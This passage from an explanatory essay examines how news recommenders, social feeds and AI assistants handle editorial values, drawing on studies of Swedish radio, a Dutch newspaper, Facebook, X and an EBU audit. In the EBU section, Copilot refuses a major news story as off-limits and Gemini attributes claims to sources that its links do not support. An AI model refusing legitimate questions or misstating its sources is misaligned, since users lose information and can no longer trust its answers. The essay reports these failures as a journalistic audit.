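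So the algorithm worked partly as a style guide, changing what journalists produced as well as the order in which people heard it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants software to carry an editorial duty, but it also means that a badly chosen category would harm the journalism as well as the playlist.

Since 2023, listeners have been able to complain to an official review board about news clips in the app. In 2025 the board faulted an item in the app about a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Berlin because it also mentioned that a well-known Holocaust survivor had been buried in the city that day, which the board thought made the two events sound connected. Since January 2026, if the board orders Sveriges Radio to publish such a ruling, the broadcaster must generally do so where people who heard the original are likely to come across it. Few newspapers promise this. The 2025 ruling concerned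 the wording of a single item, but a playlist could leave the same false impression if it happened to put two separate clips side by side, even though no editor had written anything linking them.

### An experiment at a Dutch newspaper

*Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch business daily, started instead with a ranking system that learned from clicks, and its staff tried to add an editorial value to it. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports the results. All three researchers worked for the newspaper's publisher. The experiment is old now, but it used real readers on a live site, and the study gives the formulas.

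Every night the system trained a new model on the previous seven days of clicks. The model used 60 features, including an article's author, tags and length, and how closely these matched the reader's past reading. It used no demographic data, such as age or sex. It gave each article a confidence score for each reader, roughly the likelihood of a click. The site showed the highest-scoring articles in three places, including a box of five at the top right of the front page.

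To choose the values, the newspaper took part in academic research on what journalists want from such systems, then held its own interviews and meetings with developers, data scientists and journalists. Offering fresh news and being able to surprise people came out as both important and technically feasible. The team tested only freshness, which was unlikely to make anyone's front page worse and was easy to compute because it depends on a single article. Diversity would have been harder to add because the system would have had to compare each article with the others on offer, making the page slower to load.

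In an earlier month-long test, the team compared the system's top five recommendations for each of 115 readers with the five articles that editors highlighted on the front page. The paper published about 70 articles a day. Editors refilled their five slots about twelve times a day, and their picks covered 30 percent of the articles. One reader's recommendations covered 12 percent, but those of all the readers together covered 77 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the duty is to each reader, who got a narrower selection, or to the readership as a whole, which got a much wider one.

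The readers' clicks that month also covered more sections, tags and authors than in the month before. But there was no comparison group, and both were summer months.

The team called its measure of freshness "dynamism". It is the share of a list that is new since the last update, so if one article out of five changes, dynamism is 0.2. To increase it, Lu and colleagues re-ranked the articles. They gave each one a recency score and averaged this equally with the click score. The recency score was

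1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + *h*)),

where *h* is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication. Later articles get higher scores, but the curve flattens quickly. By the tenth day of the test, being a day newer was worth less than a tenth of what it had been worth on the second. The bonus for freshness was thus fading while the experiment ran, which the paper doesn't discuss.

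The test ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019. The team randomly assigned 1,108 long-standing readers, all volunteers, to the old ranking or the new one. Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980, and diversity and surprise rose slightly. The team scored accuracy from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the articles people clicked were nearer the top. Accuracy rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in the front-page box, but fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in a list of stories from the past week and from 0.498 to 0.474 on a separate page of recommendations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

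The team concludes that an editorial value can be added "without loss of accuracy", and that readers moved towards more dynamic reading. The evidence for both claims is thin. Failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none, and a fall of 5 percent on the recommendations page would matter to a publisher if it were real. The team also measured dynamism in the lists that people were shown, not in what they went on to read. Freshness is an easy case because people tend to want new news. Promoting stories that readers are inclined to skip, such as coverage of a dull but important pension reform, would be a much harder test.

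### What publishers have done since

Research on such values is now plentiful, but practice has moved more slowly. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, cite a review of 183 papers on news ranking that looked beyond predicting clicks accurately. Van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, found that people who work on Dutch news recommenders tend to put immediate business goals first. They attribute this to practical constraints rather than bad intentions, which fits what happened to diversity at *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

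Denmark's public broadcaster, DR, tunes its recommendations for what it calls "intentional friction", mixing genres so that people come across programmes they didn't know they wanted. But Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *The Nordic algorithm* reports that only human editors control the most prominent row on its platform, and that DR keeps algorithms out of all news curation to protect its impartiality.

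YepNews, a site that draws on European public broadcasters, has gone further with automation. Its "Public Service Algorithm" uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to score articles for relevance across borders, constructive answers, underrepresented voices and depth. The project has been testing whether it can use these scores to preselect stories for the page from the thousands that arrive each day. In February 2025, Sveriges Radio launched an AI news search that answers questions from its own journalism and cites the stories it used. The search tool runs on a chatbot developed by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and won the Prix Italia for digital innovation (EBU, 2025).

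### Who sets the weight

Any system that mixes clicks with editorial values needs a number that says how much each counts. An invented example shows what that number does. Suppose a news site ranks its stories by

Score = (1 − λ) × click probability + λ × editorial value,

where λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. Story A is about a footballer's divorce. Its click probability is 0.30 and its editorial value is 0.2. Story B is about a city's plan to close two fire stations, with a click probability of 0.10 and an editorial value of 0.9.

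| λ | Story A | Story B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.34 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |

Story A leads by 0.20 on clicks, and story B leads by 0.70 on editorial value. They tie when (1 − λ) × 0.20 = λ × 0.70, which gives λ = 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. Above that, B, the fire station story, ranks first. If the click estimates are right, the site then gets about 20 fewer clicks for every 100 people who see the top story.

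The weight's effect depends on the ratings it multiplies. If the site's editors were as cautious as the Swedish local desks were, they might give A 0.45 and B 0.55. The two stories would then tie at λ = 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, so a site that announced a λ of 0.3 would still lead with the divorce.

The team at *Het Financieele Dagblad* set the weight at 0.5 because that worked best on past reading data. (Its λ multiplies the click score rather than the editorial value, but at 0.5 this makes no difference.) Choosing the weight this way is reasonable for tuning software but strange for settling an editorial question, because past reading data shows what people clicked, and the editorial value is there to depart from that now and then. Sveriges Radio has no click term in its news ranking, but someone still had to decide how many points an on-location report should get and how quickly those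 points should decrease.

Bastian and colleagues argue that journalists can no longer use not being programmers as an excuse, and need at least a basic understanding of the tools that distribute their work. The example supports them, because the choice of λ determines how much of its audience a newsroom will risk for an important story, and a newspaper would normally leave that decision to its editor-in-chief.

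Readers cannot work out λ from the page. Someone who sees the fire stations above the divorce could infer that λ is greater than 0.22 only if they knew both stories' click probabilities and editorial ratings. Publishing the weight alone would not be enough either, as the example of the cautious editors shows. A site would also have to publish its ratings, ideally next to each story. YepNews says its algorithm openly displays how it scores content, which is a step in this direction. Zachrison describes the Swedish system's criteria in detail but does not say how many points each is worth.

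### Diverse compared with what?

Diversity, one of the values that journalists care about most, is much harder to define than freshness. The Dutch team used a common measure, which is the average difference between the two articles in every possible pair on a list. For example, if a list has three stories about politics and two about sport, six of the ten pairs contain stories from different sections, so the list scores 0.6. The editors' front-page selections averaged 0.60 on this measure and the personalised lists 0.74.

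This measure rewards variety between sections, whether or not the differences matter to anyone. Five stories from five sections score a perfect 1 even if they all quote the same government minister. Two articles that argue opposite sides of a war score 0 if both belong to the foreign section.

A more flexible approach compares distributions. Bastian and colleagues mention RADio, a framework that Sanne Vrijenhoek and others presented in 2022 to tie diversity measures to explicit norms. It measures how far the mix of items in a recommended list is from the mix in a reference set, and gives more weight to items near the top. To illustrate with a simpler distance, suppose a newspaper's output today is 50 percent politics, 30 percent business and 20 percent sport, and the system gives a football fan a list that is 10 percent politics, 10 percent business and 80 percent sport. The gaps are 40,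 20 and 60 points. Half their sum is 60 points, or a distance of 0.6 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. But if the fan's past reading had the same mix as the list, the distance between the list and that history is 0.

Whether the list is good depends on the choice of reference, and that depends on what one thinks citizens in a democracy need from the news. On a liberal view, people are the best judges of their own interests, so a list close to the fan's history serves the fan well. On a participatory view, people must know about the same public issues to govern themselves together, so the fan's list should be close to everyone else's, at least on the main stories. Deliberative theorists want citizens to hear the reasons of those they disagree with. They would look at the mix of viewpoints rather than topics, perhaps with an even split as the target, though an even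 split would be false balance where the evidence is lopsided. Critical theorists think that ordinary news coverage already favours the powerful, so they would want a list far from the newspaper's usual output, with more room for people the paper tends to ignore.

These targets conflict, and better measurement will not reconcile them. Sveriges Radio has in effect combined the participatory view, through its shared playlists, with the critical view, through its extra credit for neglected communities. A business newspaper whose subscribers pay for news about their own industries could reasonably lean towards the liberal view. A company that promises a "diverse" feed without specifying which view it means has made a vague promise.

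### What a score leaves out

Many journalists would object that news judgement can't be reduced to ratings. An editor considers what else happened that day, what the audience already knows, and whether something about the story seems off. A rating captures only the criteria someone thought to put on the form, and people then start tailoring their work to those criteria.

Swedish public radio's checklist was supposed to reward closeness to the public. According to the ethnography, it came to prescribe news that feels authentic because listeners can hear the place and the reporter's presence there. The doctoral thesis *Spellistejournalistik* found that managers, with a distracted online listener in mind, encouraged journalists to shorten their clips and add appealing background sound. It concludes that the line between public service and commercial news work often blurred. A reporter who records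 a street market earns credit for being on location, while one who spends a month in an office reading procurement contracts does not, even though the second reporter may do more for the public.

The best reply is that editors used proxies long before software, and mostly kept them to themselves. Mr. Gates, the wire editor of 1949, wrote down his reasons for only one week, because a researcher asked him to. At Sveriges Radio, editors must rate every story, and colleagues can dispute the rating. Zachrison says that news desks now argue over why an investigation that took months counts as merely "standard", and what would make it "large". If the checklist gives too little weight to work with documents, the newsroom can see that and change it. Helberger and colleagues, whom Bastian and colleagues quote with approval, likewise think that responsible use of AI in journalism depends less on lists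 of values than on a process for contesting and revising them.

This reply is convincing when people do the rating, as at Sveriges Radio, where editors assess about 350 clips a day and can defend each score. It is less convincing when a language model does the rating. Bastian and colleagues point out that a ranking formula can be written down and inspected, whereas a language model is a black box even to experts. An editor can disagree with the model's rating of an article's depth but can't rely on the model's explanation of that rating. There is still strong pressure to use such models, because no newsroom could rate by hand the thousands of articles that reach YepNews every day, let alone the posts on a social media platform.

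## Social media feeds with editors removed and values added

Facebook once paid people to edit a small part of its site. Trending Topics, which it launched in 2014, was a short list of news subjects beside the main feed. Software spotted subjects that many users had suddenly begun to discuss, and a team of contractors, many of them young journalists, decided which to accept and gave each one a name and a short summary. They could also mark a subject as important after checking how prominently ten leading news outlets were covering it.

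### The end of Trending Topics

In May 2016 the technology website Gizmodo published allegations by anonymous former Facebook curators. One said colleagues had routinely kept out stories that interested conservative readers. Others said managers had told them to add subjects the software had not picked. John Thune, the Republican chair of the US Senate's commerce committee, asked Facebook to explain.

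*Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) reports the findings of Facebook's two-week internal investigation. Curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates", and most of the subjects they were accused of suppressing had appeared on the list more than once. Stretch, Facebook's general counsel at the time, conceded that the investigation could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

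Nobody has shown that curators suppressed conservative news for political reasons, but Facebook did not fully rule this out. Only the company could see the data, and equal approval rates would not reveal bias in the subjects that curators added by hand or in the summaries they wrote.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Facebook admitted that its guidance before July 2015 may have shut out some popular topics, because it blocked or delayed those that major news organisations weren't covering. This was a fairly sensible verification rule, but it would have delayed stories that began on conservative websites and that the big newspapers ignored longer than others. It could produce the pattern the former curator described without any curator taking sides.

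Stretch promised refresher training for the curators and announced that Facebook would stop using lists of news outlets to find topics, confirm them or judge their importance. In late August, Facebook dismissed the curators and left a smaller team to check that each topic referred to a real event. Within three days, Trending Topics promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and explained that the topic had qualified because enough articles mentioned it. A quick check of ten leading outlets would probably have stopped it. Facebook closed Trending Topics in June 2018, saying that people found it less and less useful.

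One embarrassing story doesn't prove that the software made more mistakes than the curators had, and Facebook never published error rates for the two periods. But the episode is some evidence that removing editors doesn't make a company neutral. The software still needed a rule for what deserved attention, and it treated a subject as important if enough people wrote about it. That is an editorial judgement, and a few websites can exploit it by copying each other.

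### What engagement ranking selects

The main feeds matter far more than a list in the margin, and they usually rank posts by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested which tweets this kind of ranking selects. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter, as X was called until July 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which appeared in random order.

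The researchers give the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets ordinarily vary. Tweets in the engagement feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The engagement feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading its tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

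Twitter's own tests showed that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking switched on, which a defender of the ranking could take as evidence that they like it. Milli and colleagues checked this by asking participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The engagement feed did very slightly better for tweets in general, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. What people click on and what they say they want differ most clearly in politics, where editors' duties matter most.

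The researchers therefore built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated most highly. Its tweets were happier and less hostile in tone than those in the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell much further and the tilt towards the reader's own side did not grow.

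The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so a feed that drew on the whole platform might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid editorial choices by giving users what they ask for, because a newspaper that printed only the politics its readers endorsed would be popular but one-sided.

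These reactions were to single tweets and may fade. Academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave people chronological feeds around the 2020 US election and detected no change in affective polarization, the hostility people feel towards the opposing party. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Gauthier and others also found no change in affective polarization when X users switched between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

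### Demoting hostility

A feed's ranking objective can also be replaced instead of removed. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes directly into goals for a ranking system. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on people's real X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

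A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a large language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicized facts. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what people saw.

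The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The feeds changed only after the first three days. In one experiment, the software pushed polarizing posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, cutting the group's exposure by 91 percent. In the other, it inserted extra polarizing posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties.

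The effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The researchers detected no significant change in visits, reposts or likes.

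Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They chose three new ranking methods through a competition, added two of their own, and assigned 9,386 people to one of these five methods or to the platforms' normal ranking. Their extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for six months around the 2024 US election.

The team found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five methods combined. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on the thermometer, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Two of the methods had significant effects individually. One promoted compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage (0.042 standard deviations). The other inserted stories from 95 credible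 news outlets with varied politics (0.044).

The effects are tiny and uncertain. The team measured ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the result is similar in direction and rough size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the extension could not change feeds on phones and because politicians and journalists might post differently if outrage no longer benefited them. This is plausible, but no experiment of this kind can test it.

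The changes seem unlikely to hurt the companies much. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially those who got the extra news or the posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extra news, which came closest to what an editor would do, did not measurably improve what people knew about the news, so a feed may make opponents a little less hostile without informing anyone.

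### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Some of these methods draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has 700 left-wing users and 300 right-wing users, and scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. A post that every left-wing user and no right-wing user approves of would get 700 approvals but score zero.

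| Post | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about how stupid right-wing voters are | 80% | 5% | 57.5% | 5 |
| A documented report that the right-wing mayor took bribes | 70% | 15% | 53.5% | 15 |
| A clear account of what a new housing law does to rents | 50% | 45% | 48.5% | 45 |

Ranking by overall approval puts the joke first, since the left-wing majority needs no right-wing votes to put it there. Bridging puts the account of the housing law first instead, because it rewards posts that both groups approve of and stops the larger group from deciding everything.

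But the report on the mayor, which is probably the most important of the three, now ranks far below the explainer because the mayor's supporters dislike it. An editor with a duty to act as a watchdog would lead with it. Bridging measures how widely people accept a post, and people can reject a true story or agree on a false one. Someone also has to decide which divide to bridge. If the platform had split its users into tenants and landlords, the housing post might have come last.

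A platform can find out what each group approves of by counting votes or predicting them. X counts votes in Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts. A note appears to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Stray and colleagues included a method that used predictions instead. It replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The replacements also had to be about public affairs. Without that requirement, the method would favor posts such as pictures of puppies.

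Ranking posts by their approval across groups produced no significant fall in polarization on its own, and people whose feeds used this method spent less time on X. The more successful method was also called "bridging", but it judged a post's tone instead, and it had a measurable effect only when it also demoted hostile posts. The best evidence so far therefore supports favoring a civil tone and reducing outrage. There is less evidence for cross-party approval, though it is the more appealing principle because nobody has to define civility.

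### What Grok does in X's feed

X has rebuilt its feed around Grok, the AI model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. It published code for the new system in January 2026, and Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The main ranking model doesn't read each post and judge its quality as a chatbot could, though the name might suggest that it does.

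In the notes to its code from May 2026, X (2026) explains the steps. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and searches the rest of X for posts similar to those the person has responded to. It removes duplicates, old posts and blocked accounts. A model with the same design as an early version of Grok, adapted for recommendations, then looks at what the person has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how likely the person is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

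Score = sum of (weight × probability of the action).

Unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights. A further step lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and the system then selects the posts with the highest scores. A separate part of the system classifies posts by subject and checks for spam and rule-breaking.

None of the fifteen probabilities is the probability that a post is true. The model also scores each post independently of the others, which makes the scores consistent and easy to store. A front-page editor considers stories together, because whether a page is fair or repetitive depends on how they fit together. Independent scores can't capture that, although the step that spreads out authors addresses a small part of the problem.

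X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), the Hamburg media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that this makes bias harder to see, because preferences that programmers once had to write down are now inside a model, which has learned that anger gets reactions. He thinks this favours right-wing populists in particular. The experiment by Milli and colleagues supports the point about anger, at least for the older Twitter ranking. It gives less support to the point about the right, because the engagement feed was more partisan and hostile for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

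Wiedemann's institute also complained that the weights were missing. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch, reported that X added them in August 2026, along with a page where frequent posters can see whether the system has labeled their accounts. X has now disclosed more than Sveriges Radio has about its own ranking system. The published weights can still mislead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release, warned that platforms change weights often and that people can use them to game the feed.

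Peter Mick, an X user, tries to track changes to the feed's algorithm by reading each release with the help of an AI assistant. According to his *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which is one person's reading, a like was recently worth 0.708 points and a "not interested" click subtracted 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. On those figures, a one-in-ten chance of a like adds about 0.07 points to a post, and a one-in-five-hundred chance of a "not interested" click subtracts about 0.11. The post would lose points overall even though fifty times as many people were likely to enjoy it as to object. Whoever raised that penalty made the feed less likely to show posts that might annoy people, which is a decision about content even if they had no particular post in mind.

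People at X make other such decisions fairly often. In July 2026 they moved replies from accounts a user follows higher up, according to Moon's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). In October Musk announced two more changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Mick also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 percent if it drew unusually many reposts relative to its likes. X calls this pattern "negativity".

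### Whether choosing values is partisan

If platforms started demoting hostility on purpose, many people would object that they were taking sides, and the objection is serious. A post might argue that the other party's leader tried to overturn an election, that the party's voters excused it, that they can't be trusted with power again, and that nobody should make deals with them. A language model could easily find four of the eight signs in that post and rank it so low that few people would see it. Yet the facts might be right and the anger deserved. Many reformers whom people now admire were hostile to their opponents and refused to compromise.

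If one party's supporters post more insults in a given year, even a fairly applied rule against insults will demote more of their posts, and they will see it as censorship. Piccardi and colleagues found that the effect on people's feelings did not differ by party. That is reassuring about readers, but it doesn't show whose posts the software demoted. Equal demotion rates wouldn't settle the matter either. Facebook reported almost exactly equal approval rates in 2016 and satisfied few of its critics, and if one side did behave worse, equal rates would be a kind of false balance.

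The usual reply is that ranking by engagement also reflects a value judgment. Someone decided to count a share for more than a like and to leave truth out of the ranking. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often. Every ranking requires a choice about what to put first, so a company makes that choice even if it declines to do so openly.

This reply refutes the claim that engagement ranking is the impartial default, but it does not show that every alternative is equally fair. A critic can accept it and still distrust the people who choose the alternative. Engagement ranking at least partly reflects what users do, whereas researchers or executives pick a list of antidemocratic attitudes. This defense of engagement ranking is weakest for political posts, where users in the study by Milli and colleagues said they would rather have seen something else.

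The *Moody* ruling also gives American companies a legal reason to choose openly, because a company that publicly denies using human judgement in its ranking weakens its best legal defence.

Some values are easier to defend than others. A rule against threats requires very little agreement about politics, but identifying "biased evaluation of politicized facts" requires someone to decide what the facts are. Editors accept that responsibility, while platforms mostly try to pass it to others. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the method that inserted news relied on outside experts' ratings of news outlets, which brought back the kind of list that Facebook abandoned in 2016. This method had the largest effect on polarization of the five, but it would also revive complaints from people whose favourite outlets were left off the list.

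Users could instead choose the values themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and others that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Letting users choose answers the charge of paternalism, and a platform could offer such a tool now. But most people never change a default, so the company would still set the values for nearly everyone. Those who did use the tool could filter out their opponents as thoroughly as the third Twitter feed did.

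## AI assistants tested against newsroom standards

An AI assistant writes its own account of the news, so journalists can grade it as they would a trainee's copy, whereas researchers who audit a feed can judge only its choice of posts, which other people wrote. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports a large test that the EBU and the BBC organised that year. In the test, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 3,062 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot.

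### Thirty questions and five criteria

The organisers began with a long list of questions that audiences had searched for, and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They ignored difficulty and included no trick questions. Some questions had a one-line answer ("Who is the Pope?"). Others needed a figure that had changed over time ("How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?") or a judgement that most broadcasters would avoid making in their own voice ("Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?").

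Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked each assistant all 30 questions in the broadcaster's own language. Some added questions about local news, but the headline figures cover only the 2,709 graded answers to the shared 30. Every question opened with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test. The journalists weren't told which assistant had written which answer.

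The journalists graded each answer on five criteria. They checked whether its facts and direct quotes were accurate, and whether the pages it cited supported its claims. They also checked whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added value judgements that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context.

An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. An answer also failed on sourcing if it had no direct link to any source, even if it was accurate. Staff at each broadcaster then checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue.

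### What the journalists found

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent. Six percent of answers confused opinion with fact.

The assistants differed widely. The table shows the percentage of each one's answers that had a significant issue. The quotes column counts only answers that contained a quote.

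| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out quotes | Quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 |

Gemini produced more than half of all the significant sourcing failures. Without it, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45 to about 34 percent, and the share with a sourcing issue falls from 31 to 18 percent. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, typically by writing "according to" a broadcaster and then linking to a different source or giving no link. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of answers.

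Yet Gemini also made the fewest significant factual errors, excluding quotes. Its 76 percent therefore mostly reflects answers that readers could not check, many of which were probably true. The EBU suspects that the opening request partly caused this, because Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without using its work. Few people word their questions like that, so ordinary users may have seen better results from Gemini.

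Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found the most problems in answers about fast-changing stories or disputed claims. Almost half the answers about the Myanmar earthquake and about President Trump's trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Many errors came from old information. Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope but also gave the date of his death. Another answer, to the BBC, described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a 2006 article.

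When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was "a misconception" and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. ChatGPT made the same mistake seven months later about the capture of Maduro.

An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11 percent. According to the source it cited, scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 percent.

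The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of 362 answers then, and in 37 percent of 237 answers in 2025. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 percent, could be. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the later results worse. But the organisers of the second round had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which should have made the results better.

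### One failed answer

On 4 June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had. It quoted a segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" as evidence, including a lewd joke about Musk's right arm. It added that a Wikipedia page described the gesture as part of his "appeals" to white supremacists, anti-Semites and conspiracy theorists.

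The only link in Gemini's answer led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. The Radio France segment existed, but it was satire, and Gemini did not label it as such. Gemini also added words to the comedian's remark while keeping it in quotation marks.

The Wikipedia claim was the most serious, and it was even harder to trace. Gemini didn't link to the page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a subscriber-only article in *Le Monde*. The user couldn't tell whose opinion it was. The answer also presented only one side, and Radio France's journalist wrote that it had "zero context, nothing".

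By an editor's standards, Gemini's answer of two short paragraphs failed on verification, sourcing and due impartiality. None of these failures came from its lack of reporters, since Musk made the gesture in public, on camera, and an editor with a web browser could have found every fault in the answer.

### When a true answer breaks the rules

The broadcasters published a companion guide for AI companies, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It says that a good answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates opinion from fact and shows where its information comes from. It also lists 38 ways an answer can fail, with examples from the study. Fourteen concern sourcing, including links that never existed and a Gemini answer that cited another Gemini chat. The entry on missing viewpoints also counts false balance as a failure, so the broadcasters are not asking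 for every view to get equal time.

One entry covers answers that breach journalistic ethics or standards. Its example is ChatGPT's answer to a question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the charges against Gjert Ingebrigtsen, a well-known athletics coach. The answer named a young victim. Norwegian news organisations had generally not done so, because the country's press code says reports on such cases should not normally identify children.

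The name was correct, as far as the toolkit records, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. The duty here is to the child rather than to the reader. Anyone determined to find the name could probably have found it elsewhere, but NRK had asked about the charges, and ChatGPT volunteered the name.

A harder objection is that the standard is Norwegian. ChatGPT answers people everywhere, and press codes differ between countries on whom a reporter may name. OpenAI would have to decide whether to follow the rules of the user's country, the rules of the country where the case is being heard, or the strictest rules that might apply. The strictest rule seems best for the names of children, since readers lose almost nothing by it. It would be a bad choice for adults accused of corruption, because some countries protect powerful people from exposure.

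In another Norwegian example from the toolkit, NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a village doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits, although it was one of the biggest stories in Norway. The toolkit also lists this refusal as a failure. An editor would have covered both cases and left out the victims' names. A list of forbidden subjects can't do this, because it requires judgement about details within a story.

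The toolkit covers only some of an editor's duties. It has no entry for failing to correct an error or for favouring an owner, because it is based on answers assessed one at a time, and neither fault is visible in a single answer.

### Audits with other yardsticks

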